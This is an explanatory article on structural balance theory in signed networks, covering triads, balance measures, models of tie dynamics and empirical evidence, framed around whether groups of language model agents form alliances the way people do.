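# Do alliances among language model agents follow structural balance?

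## Signed networks and balanced triads

Structural balance is a theory from social psychology about how friendly and hostile ties fit together in a group. Its best-known maxim is that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. If this and the related maxims hold throughout a group in which everyone has a tie to everyone else, the group is either united or split into two hostile camps. In the 1940s and 1950s, psychologists developed the theory to explain ties between people, and researchers have since applied it to states, firms and online communities.

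Since 2024 researchers have asked whether groups of language model agents behave the same way. A language model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that acts repeatedly in an environment, in this case alongside other agents. *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) says the question matters in practice because agents on social media or in a larger software system may act on their judgement of who is friendly. The paper also suggests using balance to gauge how alignment training, which is meant to make a model helpful and harmless, affects its social behaviour. Language models learn from text full of human alliances and feuds, so they might reproduce the human pattern. But developers then train most of them to be agreeable, so they might instead befriend everyone.

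### Signed networks

A signed network is a set of agents with ties between pairs of them, where each tie is either positive (friendly) or negative (hostile). In calculations, these ties have the values +1 and −1. The psychologist Dorwin Cartwright and the mathematician Frank Harary introduced this representation to balance theory in *Structural Balance* (1956). They also insisted on distinguishing between disliking someone, which is represented by a negative tie, and having no relationship with them, which is represented by the absence of a tie.

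Cartwright and Harary showed that the difference between a negative tie and a missing one matters by reworking an earlier experiment by the psychologist Jordan, whose subjects rated how unpleasant they found 64 imaginary social situations. Jordan had counted "no sort of bond or relationship" as a negative tie, and found a mean unpleasantness of 46 for balanced situations and 57 for unbalanced ones. When Cartwright and Harary set aside the situations with a missing bond, the means became 39 and 66, more than doubling the gap. The same choice arises in experiments with language models whenever an agent may call its view of another "neutral".

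Ties can also be directed, so A may like B while B dislikes A. Under Cartwright and Harary's definition, such a pair is already unbalanced. For simplicity, the rest of this section assumes that ties are mutual and that the network is complete, meaning that every pair of agents has a tie.

### The four kinds of triad

A triad is three agents and the three ties among them. Ignoring which agent is which, there are only four kinds.

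| Signs | Pattern | Product | Structural balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | three friends | +1 | balanced |
| + − − | two friends with a common enemy | +1 | balanced |
| + + − | one agent whose two friends are enemies | −1 | unbalanced |
| − − − | three enemies | −1 | unbalanced |

The reasoning behind the table goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider. His *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization* (1946) describes how one person, p, perceives the relations among p, another person, o, and a third person or thing that both have feelings about. Even "o likes p" means only that p believes o likes p.

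A triad of three friends is balanced because liking tends to be transitive. If p likes o and o likes q, then p will tend to like q. Heider's example is a person who wants two friends to like each other. He called this a psychological tendency, not a logical rule, and noted that romantic love is an exception. A man does not want his girlfriend to fall in love with his friend, because that love is exclusive.

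Two friends with a common enemy also fit together. Heider's illustration is that p likes o because o got rid of something p dislikes.

A triad is unbalanced when one agent has two friends who are enemies. *Continuous time model of structural balance* (Marvel et al., 2011) gives the example of Anna, who is friends with two rivals, Bill and Carl. She may try to reconcile them. If she succeeds, the triad has three friendships. If the strain ends one of her friendships, only one friendship is left. The triad is balanced in both cases.

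Heider was unsure whether three mutual enemies form a balanced triad. He had derived his rules by treating liking as if it were equality. If a = b and b = c, then a = c, which corresponds to three friends. If a = b and b ≠ c, then a ≠ c, which corresponds to two friends with a common enemy. But a, b and c can also all be different, so by this analogy three enemies ought to count as balanced. Heider did not accept this conclusion and called the case "too indetermined". His worry is understandable, because if one person dislikes a second, who dislikes a third, nothing follows about how the first and third feel about each other. Marvel et al. argue on strategic grounds that the triad is unstable, because the two people in the weakest rivalry often have an incentive to team up against the third.

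Cartwright and Harary defined a triad as balanced if the product of its three signs is positive. Under this rule, three mutual enemies are unbalanced because their product is −1. The definition also allowed the ties to be actual relations among members of a group, rather than only one individual's perceptions. Both versions make sense for language model agents. A researcher can ask one agent how it sees the others or record how all the agents treat one another, and the results may differ.

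### Why balance means at most two camps

A camp is a set of agents who are friendly to one another and hostile to everyone outside it. The central theorem connects triads, which are small and easy to check, with the shape of the whole group:

*In a complete signed network, every triad is balanced if and only if the agents divide into two camps, one of which may be empty.*

Cartwright and Harary stated a version of the theorem for networks of any shape and left the proof to a separate paper by Harary. The proof takes only a few lines for complete networks, the case that *Partitioning signed networks* (2018) also treats.

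Suppose every triad is balanced. Pick any agent A. Put A and its friends in one camp and its enemies in the other. This split fits A's own ties, so only the ties among the other agents remain to be checked.

- Take two friends of A. Their ties to A are both positive, so the tie between them must be positive for the product to be +1. They are in the same camp, as required.
- Take two enemies of A. Their ties to A are both negative and multiply to +1, so the tie between them must again be positive. They too share a camp.
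- Take a friend and an enemy of A. Their ties to A multiply to −1, so the tie between them must be negative. They are in opposite camps.

Every remaining tie is one of these. For the converse, suppose the group divides into two such camps, and take any three agents. If all three are in one camp, the triad is + + +. Otherwise, two are in one camp and the third is in the other, so the triad is + − −. Both are balanced, which completes the proof.

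Balance is therefore a strict condition. A group of n agents can form two camps in 2^(n−1) ways, counting the all-friendly group as one of them. Five agents have 16 balanced arrangements out of 1,024 possible ones: one with everybody friendly, five with one agent against the other four, and ten with three agents against two.

Checking only triads can miss imbalance when some pairs of agents have no tie. For example, four agents in a ring, each tied only to its two neighbours, form no triads. If three of the ties are positive and one is negative, no division into two camps fits the signs of the ties. This is why Cartwright and Harary's general definition requires the product of the signs to be positive around every closed loop of ties, whatever its length.

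They also worked out what balance implies for influence. Suppose agents move towards the opinions of those they like and away from the opinions of those they dislike. In a balanced group, one agent's opinion then pushes a given other agent in the same direction whichever route it takes through the group. Opinions tend to become uniform within each camp and opposed between the two.

### More than two camps

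Structural balance allows at most two opposing camps, but many groups have three or more rival factions. In 1967 the sociologist James Davis proposed a weaker condition, called clustering balance or weak balance, which accepts three mutual enemies. In a complete network, it forbids only triads with exactly one negative tie.

If no triad has two friendly ties and one hostile tie, a friend of a friend is always a friend. Friends can therefore form any number of separate groups, each hostile to all the others. Heider had tried this equality analogy and then backed away from it.

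Under Davis's condition, a group with three or more orderly factions counts as balanced, whereas the stricter rule would score it as partly disordered. The condition also admits a much less interesting case, in which every agent is hostile to every other. Each agent is then a camp of one, and the network has perfect clustering balance although nobody has an ally. Anyone reporting that agents "achieved balance" therefore has to specify which kind. Cisneros-Velarde counted both kinds and found that the language models tested differed in which one they reached.

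### Balance without any camps

A network in which every tie is positive passes both tests. Cartwright and Harary noted that one of the two subsets in their theorem may be empty. Physicists who study signed networks call the all-positive state the "paradise state".

A high balance score is probably the easiest result to misread for language model agents, because it can describe either two hostile blocs or a group in which all the agents like each other. In Cisneros-Velarde's three-agent groups, the balanced triads that Meta's Llama 3 models formed were overwhelmingly all-positive, and an all-positive triad contains no alliance against anyone. The balance score therefore has to be interpreted alongside the number of hostile ties.

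*Structural balance in complex networks*, a review of the field by Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026), describes balance as consistency and notes that a perfectly balanced society can also be polarised, so the score does not measure harmony either.

### Measuring partial balance

Most real groups are not perfectly balanced, so researchers commonly use two measures of how balanced a group is. The balanced share is the percentage of triads that are balanced. The frustration index is the smallest number of ties whose sign must change to make the whole network balanced.

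In an example network of five agents, A, B and C are all friends with one another, and so are D and E. Ties between the two groups are hostile, except that A and D are friends. The network therefore has five positive ties and five negative ones.

Five agents form ten triads. The friendship between A and D belongs to three of them, and it spoils all three:

- A, B and D: A is friends with both B and D, who are enemies.
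- A, C and D: A is friends with both C and D, who are enemies.
- A, D and E: D is friends with both A and E, who are enemies.

The other seven triads are balanced, so the balanced share is 70%. The frustration index is 1 because some triads are unbalanced and a single change, making A and D enemies, would balance every triad.

If all ten ties become hostile, the balanced share falls to 0%, since every triad consists of three enemies. The frustration index rises to 4, because the smallest repair splits the agents into a pair and a trio and makes all ties within each group friendly, which takes one change in the pair and three in the trio. Under Davis's rule, the same network would score 100%.

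A network with no balanced triads can still have a low frustration index. In an example from Vaccario and colleagues, six triads share one negative tie and every other tie is positive. None of the triads is balanced, but changing the sign of the shared tie balances the whole network. The balanced share also depends on group size. In an otherwise balanced complete network, one tie with the wrong sign lowers the share by 100 percentage points with three agents, 30 with five and about 7 with ten. Shares from groups of different sizes are therefore hard to compare directly, and it helps to have the frustration index as well.

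The drawback of the frustration index is that it is hard to compute. Checking whether a network is perfectly balanced is fast, but finding the index is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient for all large networks (Scali and Kyriienko, 2026, *Learning structural balance of graphs from quantum spectral features*). Most agent experiments are small enough that this is not a problem. Five agents can be divided in only 16 ways, and Scali and Kyriienko solved 12-node networks exactly in milliseconds.

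### How much balance chance produces

A balanced share of 70% sounds high, but random signs produce a good deal of balance too. Suppose each tie is positive with probability p, independently of the others. The average value of a tie is then

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Because the ties are independent, the average product of the three ties in a triad is (2p − 1)³. Let q be the probability that the triad is balanced. The product is +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, so its average is also 2q − 1. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for q gives

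q = (1 + (2p − 1)³) / 2.

This is also the expected share of balanced triads in the whole network, since overlap between triads does not change the average. The table also gives the percentage of triads that would be all-friendly (p³) and the percentage that would pass Davis's weaker test (1 − 3p²(1 − p)).

| Chance that a tie is positive | Expected balanced share | All-friendly triads | Expected share under clustering balance |
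|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.4% | 0.1% | 97.3% |
| 0.3 | 46.8% | 2.7% | 81.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.7 | 53.2% | 34.3% | 55.9% |
| 0.9 | 75.6% | 72.9% | 75.7% |

If agents were friendly nine times out of ten, regardless of who is friends with whom, about 76% of their triads would still be balanced, and nearly all of those would be triads of three friends. Clustering balance is instead inflated by hostility, so a group that is hostile nine times out of ten would score 97% on it by chance.

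In the five-agent example, half the ties are positive, so the share of balanced triads expected by chance is 50%. The observed 70% is higher, but a single small group is weak evidence. If a coin flip decided each of the ten signs, seven or more triads would be balanced in 11 cases out of 64, or about 17% of the time, so experiments need many runs.

The formula also assumes that all agents are equally friendly, which is often false. The usual remedy is a null model, a randomised version of the network that keeps some of its features and scrambles the rest. According to Vaccario and colleagues, conclusions about triads of three enemies in human social networks can reverse depending on whether the null model preserves each member's own proportion of friendly ties. They recommend reporting more than one measure and explicitly justifying the null model.

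### Being balanced, becoming balanced, and why

Heider's theory was about change from the start. He wrote, "If no balanced state exists, then forces towards this state will arise." No balance score can show everything this claim covers.

A claim that a network is balanced describes it at one moment. The balanced share and the frustration index can support that claim if they show more balance than would be expected by chance.

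Showing that a network moves towards balance requires observations from at least two points in time, and preferably a long series, because a network can be highly balanced without becoming more so. For example, *Structural Balance in Real-World Social Networks* (2024) cites two analyses of relations between countries from 1946 to 1999. One scored the network at roughly 0.86 or above, where 1 is perfect balance, and the other found no drift towards balance over the period.

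It is hardest to show that balance is the reason for the movement, because other causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose each agent holds a yes-or-no opinion on one question, befriends those who agree and falls out with those who disagree. The network splits into two camps and is perfectly balanced, though no agent considered how two others felt about each other. In a group experiment with 480 participants, Galesic, Olsson and colleagues (2025) found that balanced triads can arise even when people attend only to their own direct relationships (*Experimental evidence confirms that triadic social balance can be achieved through dyadic interactions*).

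For language models, an even simpler rival explanation is that agents just grow friendlier as a conversation goes on. As p, the probability that a tie is positive, rises from 0.5 towards 1, the share of balanced triads climbs from 50% towards 100%. Politeness alone could therefore produce a steady movement towards balance.

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the tie between B and C, hold everything else fixed, and see whether A revises its view of either of them. This is unusually easy with language model agents, because the experimenter can write the relationship between B and C directly into the text A reads, then rerun the same situation with only the sign of that relationship reversed.

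## How friendly and hostile ties change in balance models

Heider predicted that unbalanced relations would create pressure for change, but this prediction does not specify who changes which tie, or when. Models of balance dynamics add explicit rules for these changes. Some rules almost always produce balance, while others almost never do. The rules that produce balance also differ in the conditions under which a group becomes entirely friendly or splits into two opposing camps.

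### Repairing one triad at a time

Antal, Krapivsky and Redner proposed two rules in *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks* (2005). Both assume a complete network with mutual ties and change the sign of one tie at a time.

Their local triad dynamics repeats the following step. Pick a triad at random. If it is balanced, do nothing. Otherwise, change one of its ties:

- If all three agents are enemies, one pair becomes friends.
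- If one agent has two friends who are enemies, the enemies reconcile with probability r. With probability 1 − r, one of the two friendships turns hostile instead.

Reversing one tie in an unbalanced triad always balances that triad, but it can unbalance others. In a group of N agents, each tie belongs to N − 2 triads, so the change also switches the other N − 3 from balanced to unbalanced or the reverse. Antal and colleagues compare this to a couple whose separation forces their friends to reconsider their own relationships, which can then upset others.

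The outcome depends on r. Let p be the share of friendly ties, and suppose that the signs are independent. A random triad consists of three enemies with probability (1 − p)³, and repairing it adds a friendly tie. It has exactly one hostile tie with probability 3p²(1 − p), and repairing it adds a friendly tie with probability r or removes one with probability 1 − r. Gains and losses cancel when

(1 − p)³ = 3(1 − 2r)p²(1 − p).

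One solution is the all-friendly state, p = 1. If r is below 1/2, there is another:

p = 1 / (1 + √(3(1 − 2r))).

A large group settles at this second value. For example, if each tie in an unbalanced triad is equally likely to change, then r = 1/3 and p = 1/2. Antal and colleagues showed that the signs in this state are uncorrelated, so half of the triads are balanced. A large group can therefore repair triads constantly and still be no more balanced than a network whose signs were set by coin flips. If r is 1/2 or more, reconciliation is at least as common as falling out, and the group becomes all friendly.

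A finite group with r below 1/2 eventually splits into two camps by chance and stops changing, but the time this takes grows roughly as e^(N²). At r = 1/2, the time to reach the all-friendly state grows as N^(4/3), and above 1/2 it grows only as the logarithm of N.

Local triad dynamics can change any tie in the chosen triad, but a language model agent usually controls only its own behaviour. Vaccario and colleagues describe a version by Górski and colleagues in which a chosen agent may change only its own ties. Large groups then become all friendly only if agents that can either make peace with an enemy or drop a friend make peace more than 75% of the time. This threshold is higher than in local triad dynamics because an agent whose two friends are enemies of each other cannot reconcile them and can only drop one.

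### Avoiding changes that make matters worse

Antal and colleagues' other rule, constrained triad dynamics, accounts for every triad that a tie belongs to. Each step selects a tie at random and changes its sign if that would reduce the number of unbalanced triads in the network. If the number would stay the same, the tie changes sign with probability 1/2. If the number would rise, the tie keeps its sign.

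Under this rule, the time to reach a final state grows only as the logarithm of N, and the starting ties determine which state the group reaches. In simulations of large groups, starting with less than about 40% friendly ties led to two camps of nearly equal size. As the starting share rose above 40%, one camp became increasingly dominant, and above about 65% the whole group became friendly.

Small groups are less predictable. Vaccario and colleagues report that groups of up to seven agents with random starting signs were equally likely to end in any balanced arrangement. This is because reversing all ties between some of the agents and the rest leaves the product of signs in every triad unchanged, so the rule favours no balanced arrangement over another. Five agents whose ties are equally likely to start friendly or hostile should therefore end up all friendly in only one run in 16. If language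 model agents do so much more often, this kind of triad repair cannot fully explain it.

### Jammed states

A jammed state is an unbalanced network in which changing the sign of any single tie would not reduce the number of unbalanced triads. Antal and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which any such change would increase the number, so constrained triad dynamics stops there permanently.

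The smallest jammed states in this strict sense have nine agents. One example consists of three groups, A, B and C, each with three members who are friends with one another and hostile to everyone else. Take a hostile tie between a member of A and a member of B. It belongs to seven triads:

- In four of them, the remaining agent is in A or B. These triads contain two friends with a common enemy, so they are balanced.
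- In three of them, the remaining agent is in C. These triads contain three enemies, so they are unbalanced.

Making the tie friendly would balance three triads and unbalance four. Every triad with a friendly tie is already balanced, so making one of those ties hostile would be even worse. The group therefore stays at 27 unbalanced triads out of 84, although it has perfect clustering balance.

A single mistake can be enough to free the group from this trap. If a member of A mistakenly befriended one member of B, the number of unbalanced triads would rise to 28. Befriending a second would bring it back to 27, and befriending the last would reduce it to 24.

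Antal and colleagues proved that strict jammed states exist only in groups of nine agents or of eleven or more, so groups of three or five cannot jam under this rule. In large groups, jammed states far outnumber balanced ones. *Social Balance on Networks* (2022) showed that the number of jammed states grows faster than exponentially with group size, and that a group can reach one from any starting state that doesn't have too many friendships. Yet in Antal and colleagues' simulations, large groups rarely ended in a jammed state, except when they started with only hostile ties. For those groups, the risk of jamming declined slowly with size.

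Jamming is easier when ties can be one-sided, so that A may like B while B dislikes A. *Gain and loss of esteem, direct reciprocity and Heider balance* (2016) found at least 80 jammed states among just five agents, compared with 16 balanced ones.

### Ties of different strengths

The rules above treat mild dislike and bitter hatred alike. Marvel and colleagues analysed a continuous model, based on work by Kułakowski, Gawroński and Gronek, in which a number x_ij gives the strength of the tie between agents i and j. Positive numbers are friendly and negative ones hostile. The matrix X of all these numbers changes according to

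dX/dt = X²,

which for a single tie means

dx_ij/dt = Σ_k x_ik x_kj.

Each agent k affects the tie between i and j. The tie becomes friendlier if i and j both like or both dislike k, since the product of their feelings toward k is then positive, and more hostile if they disagree about k. Stronger feelings have a larger effect. The sum over k includes i and j themselves, so the diagonal entries x_ii, which Marvel and colleagues interpret as self-approval, also affect the tie.

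The model has an exact solution. For a single number, dx/dt = x² gives x(t) = x(0)/(1 − x(0)t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/x(0) if x(0) is positive. The matrix solution has the same form:

X(t) = X(0)[I − tX(0)]⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

To see why camps appear, break the starting matrix into its eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per agent, that multiplication by X(0) only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If w_m are the eigenvectors, each with length 1, and λ_m their eigenvalues, then

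X(t) = Σ_m [λ_m / (1 − λ_m t)] w_m w_mᵀ.

The eigenvectors stay fixed while their weights change. As t approaches 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, the weight of the leading eigenvector grows without limit, so that eigenvector determines the sign of each tie. Two agents become friends if their entries in it have the same sign and enemies if their entries have opposite signs. If all the entries have the same sign, all the agents become friends.

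The argument requires that λ₁ be positive and larger than every other eigenvalue, and that the leading eigenvector have no zero entries. Marvel and colleagues proved that the probability of a random starting matrix meeting these conditions approaches 1 as the group grows.

### An example with three agents

Suppose the starting ties are 0.6 between agents 1 and 2, 0.2 between 1 and 3, and −0.4 between 2 and 3. The diagonal is zero. Agent 1 therefore has a close friend and a casual friend who dislike each other. At the start, the rate of change of each tie is the product of the other two:

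- 1–2: 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08
- 1–3: 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24
- 2–3: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

The casual friendship is the weakest tie and is under the most pressure to change. The largest eigenvalue is about 0.64, with eigenvector (0.61, 0.74, −0.27), also approximate. The entries for agents 1 and 2 are positive and the entry for agent 3 is negative, so the model predicts that 1 and 2 will unite against 3.

The exact solution shows when this happens. With D = 1 − 0.56t² + 0.096t³, the ties are

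x₁₂ = (0.6 − 0.08t)/D, x₁₃ = (0.2 − 0.24t)/D, x₂₃ = (−0.4 + 0.12t)/D.

| Time | Tie 1–2 | Tie 1–3 | Tie 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | −0.07 | −0.52 |
| 1.5 | 7.50 | −2.50 | −3.44 |

The tie between 1 and 3 turns hostile at t = 0.2/0.24, or about 0.83. The other two ties keep their signs until all three become infinite at t = 1/λ₁, or about 1.56.

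For three agents with a zero diagonal and ties of unequal strength, the weakest tie in an unbalanced triad always changes sign. If the ties start at 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, the hostile tie is the weakest, so the two enemies become friends. If one of the friendly ties were the weakest, it would turn hostile instead. The same three signs can lead to either outcome, so an experiment that records only signs cannot test this prediction.

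In large groups with random starting ties, the outcome depends on the average starting tie. If it is positive, all or nearly all of the agents end up in one friendly camp. If it is zero or negative, they split into two camps. These are about equal in size when the average is zero, and simulations suggest the same when it is negative. The threshold is therefore an average of zero, whereas in constrained triad dynamics about 65% of the starting ties must be friendly for everyone to become friends.

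No real relationship becomes infinitely strong, but Marvel and colleagues are interested only in the pattern of signs, which settles before the tie strengths in their model become infinite. A common way to prevent infinite strengths is to multiply the rate of change of each tie's strength, x_ij, by 1 − x_ij², which keeps it between −1 and 1. According to Vaccario and colleagues, this makes stable unbalanced states possible again.

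### The homophily and influence updates

When A's opinion of B can differ from B's opinion of A, A can judge B by whom B likes or by who likes B. Mei, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2017) modeled these as separate rules in *Dynamic Social Balance and Convergent Appraisals via Homophily and Influence Mechanisms*, where x_ij is i's opinion of j.

The homophily update compares how i and j regard each agent k:

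x_ij(t+1) = Σ_k x_ik(t) x_jk(t) / Σ_k |x_ik(t)|.

The influence update weights k's opinion of j by i's opinion of k:

x_ij(t+1) = Σ_k x_ik(t) x_kj(t) / Σ_k |x_ik(t)|.

Both rules divide by the total strength of i's opinions, which prevents any opinion from becoming stronger than the strongest one at the start.

Swapping two letters in the formula turns the homophily update into the influence update, which can change a tie in the opposite direction. Suppose A and B both like C, but C dislikes B. Under the homophily update, C is a reason for A to like B, because A and B agree about C. Under the influence update, C is a reason for A to dislike B, because A trusts C's opinion. The rules can push a tie in different directions only if some ties are one-sided, because the numerators are identical when all ties are mutual. This difference matters for language models because Cisneros-Velarde later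 wrote both rules into prompts.

The homophily update produces balance far more often than the influence update. With the homophily update, all 27,000 simulated groups of eight agents with random starting opinions met a condition that Mei and colleagues had proved equivalent to reaching balance. Random groups seldom reached balance with the influence update, and the probability fell towards zero in larger groups.

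The likely reason is reciprocity. In the homophily update, the numerator is the same for i's opinion of j and j's opinion of i, so all ties become mutual in sign after one step. Mei and colleagues consider this instant agreement somewhat unrealistic, but they showed that their convergence result still holds if agents keep part of their old opinion at each step. The influence update does nothing to make one-sided ties mutual, but it reliably produced balance when the starting ties were already mutual in sign and differed in strength only because some agents expressed all their feelings more strongly than others.

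Both rules also revise all opinions at once, which can change more ties than balance requires. In a simplified version that ignores self-opinions, each tie in a triad takes the sign of the product of the other two. If agent A has two friends, B and C, who are enemies, changing any one tie would balance the triad. When all three change together, A loses both friends, and B and C become friends with each other. An experiment therefore has to specify whether agents act in turn or simultaneously.

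### Other processes that produce camps

Camps can also form among agents that pay no attention to triads. To tell these cases apart from balance, an experimenter can reverse the tie between B and C, as before, and also vary whether A likes C. Everything B does to A stays the same. Balance predicts a crossed pattern in A's attitude to B:

| | B and C are friends | B and C are enemies |
|---|---|---|
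| A likes C | A becomes friendlier to B | A becomes more hostile to B |
| A dislikes C | A becomes more hostile to B | A becomes friendlier to B |

**Reciprocity** means treating others as they treat you. It can sustain camps that a scenario has already set up, as when two teams keep retaliating against each other. Pure reciprocity predicts no differences between the four cells, because B treats A the same way in all of them. A's attitude should change only when B starts treating A differently. Reciprocity can also help produce balance. Vaccario and colleagues describe simulations in which adding it to a version of the influence rule reliably produced balanced groups over a wide range of settings.

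**Attraction between similar agents** can produce balance when similarity means agreement on issues. *Interplay Between Homophily-Based Appraisal Dynamics and Influence-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2020) models agents who like those who agree with them and adopt the opinions of those they like, and the group becomes balanced. The homophily update above compares opinions about other agents instead of issues. An experiment can separate similarity from balance by giving agents A and B a common enemy but opposite opinions on an issue. They should become allies if balance drives their ties and enemies if similarity does. Another test is to use a question with three possible answers, because similarity can then produce three mutually hostile camps, while structural balance allows at most two.

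In **status** theory, a positive tie from A to B means that A respects B as a superior. Agents who agree on a ranking favour and reject the same agents, which can look like an alliance against those at the bottom. Status and balance theory make different predictions about loops. If A looks up to B and B looks up to C, a consistent ranking implies that C does not look up to A, whereas balance theory predicts that C's tie to A will be positive.

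Reputation can turn a whole group against one agent because of its conduct. If agents simply condemn aggression, A should think worse of B for attacking C, whether C is A's friend or enemy. Balance predicts that A will approve of the attack if C is an enemy. The distinction depends on how observers judge the attack. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model by Oishi and colleagues in which observers consider their own opinion of the victim, and that rule is itself a form of balance. Vaccario and colleagues also use the name "reputation model" for the influence rule, so the name alone does not identify the process.

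**Payoffs** can give agents a reason to form alliances. In a game by Hiller that Vaccario and colleagues discuss, agents choose friends in order to take resources from weaker enemies. In every Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own choices, the group is either all friendly or divided into internally friendly camps that are hostile to one another. Payoffs can also reproduce the crossed pattern in the table, because helping an enemy's enemy is often profitable. To test whether payoffs are driving A's choice, a researcher can change what each alliance earns while keeping all the friendships and hostilities the same. Payoffs are driving the choice if A switches sides to follow the gains.

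### What prevents balance from emerging

Noise is the best-studied obstacle to balance. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model by Malarz and Hołyst in which each tie usually takes the sign that most of its triads favour but sometimes takes the other, more often at a higher "temperature" T. A large group of N agents that starts all-friendly stays mostly friendly until T reaches about 0.58(N − 2), when about 10% of its ties are hostile. With slightly more noise, the friendly share drops abruptly to about half. A group that starts with random ties forms two camps only at a much lower temperature, so a noise level that leaves a friendly group intact can still prevent camps from forming.

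A mistake can free a group from a jammed state, but random disturbances made jamming more likely in a model by Goto and colleagues where ties also fade over time. According to Vaccario and colleagues, Goto and colleagues suggest that this happens because jammed states far outnumber balanced ones.

Balance is weaker in sparse networks because each tie belongs to fewer triads. When only a random half of the possible ties exist, an all-friendly state withstands about a quarter as much noise as it does in a complete network. On a triangular grid, where each tie belongs to just two triads, any noise destroys balance in large networks. Even without noise, simulated agents who changed only their own ties typically got stuck before reaching balance when the network was incomplete, although they always reached it when the network was complete.

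Ties that resist change can also prevent balance. If a scenario fixes three agents as mutual enemies, the group cannot become balanced whatever the others do. Ties that fade towards neutrality can keep camps from forming, especially in small groups. In the model by Goto and colleagues, a group splits into two camps only if it has more than about (β/2σ)² agents, where β is the rate of fading and σ is the spread of the starting ties. With β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 25 agents, and ties in smaller groups fade to neutral.

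Relations between countries may also tend to return towards their historical level. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) criticises the X² model for having no stable resting point and no route from war back to peace. Vaccario and colleagues describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that adds a pull towards each pair's usual relationship. When the pressure from triads is weak, this pull keeps the network at peace. When the pressure is strong enough, the network moves into conflict, and peace returns only after the pressure has fallen well below the level that started the conflict.

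## Evidence for balance among people and states

In most of the human groups that researchers have studied, balanced triads are more common than chance would produce. The evidence that whole societies settle into two camps is much weaker. The same data can also support structural balance under one null model of chance and only clustering balance under another.

### Trust and distrust on three websites

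Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010) studied three websites in *Signed Networks in Social Media*. On Epinions, a product review site, users marked which reviewers they trusted or distrusted. On Slashdot, a technology news site, users marked each other as friends or foes. On Wikipedia, users voted for or against candidates for administrator. The networks ranged from about 7,000 to 119,000 people, and between 77% and 85% of the links were positive.

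Leskovec and colleagues counted the four kinds of triad, ignoring the direction of the links. They then calculated how common each kind would be if the same signs were shuffled at random among the existing links. The table gives the actual shares, with the expected shares in brackets.

| Triad | Epinions | Slashdot | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 87.0% (62.1%) | 84.0% (46.4%) | 70.2% (48.9%) |
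| + − − | 7.1% (5.5%) | 7.2% (11.9%) | 20.7% (10.6%) |
| + + − | 5.2% (32.1%) | 7.7% (40.6%) | 8.0% (39.5%) |
| − − − | 0.7% (0.3%) | 1.1% (1.2%) | 1.1% (1.0%) |
| Balanced share | 94.1% (67.6%) | 91.2% (58.3%) | 90.9% (59.5%) |

Most of the balanced triads consist of three friends, so the balanced share mainly reflects how common friendly ties are. Leaving those triads out gives a more demanding test. Among triads with at least one hostile tie, 55% were balanced on Epinions, 45% on Slashdot and 69% on Wikipedia, compared with the 15%, 22% and 21% that shuffling would give.

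Most clearly, fewer people than expected have two friends who are enemies of each other. Triads of three enemies, which should be rare under structural balance, were slightly more common than expected on Epinions and Wikipedia. Leskovec and colleagues therefore concluded that the data fit clustering balance better.

Balance did worse in an analysis that included the direction and timing of links. The analysis covered cases where user A linked to user B after both already had a link with a third user, X. The signs and directions of the two earlier links give 16 possible situations. On Epinions, balance correctly predicted whether A would be more or less positive than usual in only 8 of them, no better than guessing. Status theory, in which a positive link expresses respect for a superior, was right in 14.

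In one common situation, X has endorsed both A and B. A was then more likely to endorse B than to endorse other users, but B was less likely to get an endorsement from A than from others. Status theory explains both findings, since X's endorsements suggest that both A and B have above-average status. Balance theory predicts only that A and B will be friends, which explains the first finding but not the second.

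Mutual relationships fitted balance theory better. When an Epinions user received a positive link and later linked back, the return link was positive 97% of the time, whereas status theory predicts a negative one. But only 3–5% of links returned an earlier link, so most of the data are one-way evaluations rather than mutual relationships.

### Friends and enemies in an online game

Pardus is an online game set in space, whose players trade, form alliances and fight. *Multirelational organization of large-scale social networks in an online world* (Szell, Lambiotte and Thurner, 2010) analyses the first 445 days of one of its three universes, where 18,819 players had interacted. On the last day there were 21,118 pairs of friends and 20,008 pairs of enemies. These similar numbers make Pardus a useful complement to the websites, where friendly links far outnumbered hostile ones.

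Szell and colleagues shuffled the signs 1,000 times and compared the results with the actual network. Both kinds of balanced triad were far more common in the actual network than in the shuffled ones, and triads with exactly one hostile tie were far rarer. Triads of three enemies were also rarer, but by a smaller margin.

The game logs also show how triads formed. When two players with a friend in common formed a tie, it was about seven times as likely to be friendly as hostile. When one player's friend was the other's enemy, a new tie was about 11 times as likely to be hostile as friendly. When two players had an enemy in common, neither kind of tie was clearly more likely. The players thus tended to become enemies of their friends' enemies, which is enough to produce many triads of two friends with a common enemy, even without a clear tendency to befriend an enemy's enemy.

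In Pardus, existing ties almost never changed sign. Players made new ties or, less often, dropped old ones. Most models of balance dynamics instead work by changing the signs of existing ties.

Hostility was also mostly one-sided. Only about 6% of the hostile pairs had listed each other as enemies, while about half of the friendly pairs had listed each other as friends. Szell and colleagues counted a tie if either player had declared it.

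### Allies and rivals among states

Gallo, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2023), in *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks*, used Correlates of War data to examine relations between countries in 13 four-year periods from 1946 to 1997. A positive tie meant an alliance, a political agreement or membership of the same intergovernmental organisation, and a negative tie meant enmity, a political disagreement or membership of different organisations. The network grew from 60 countries with 360 ties in 1946–49 to 151 countries with 1,286 ties in 1990–93, and about 88% of ties were positive.

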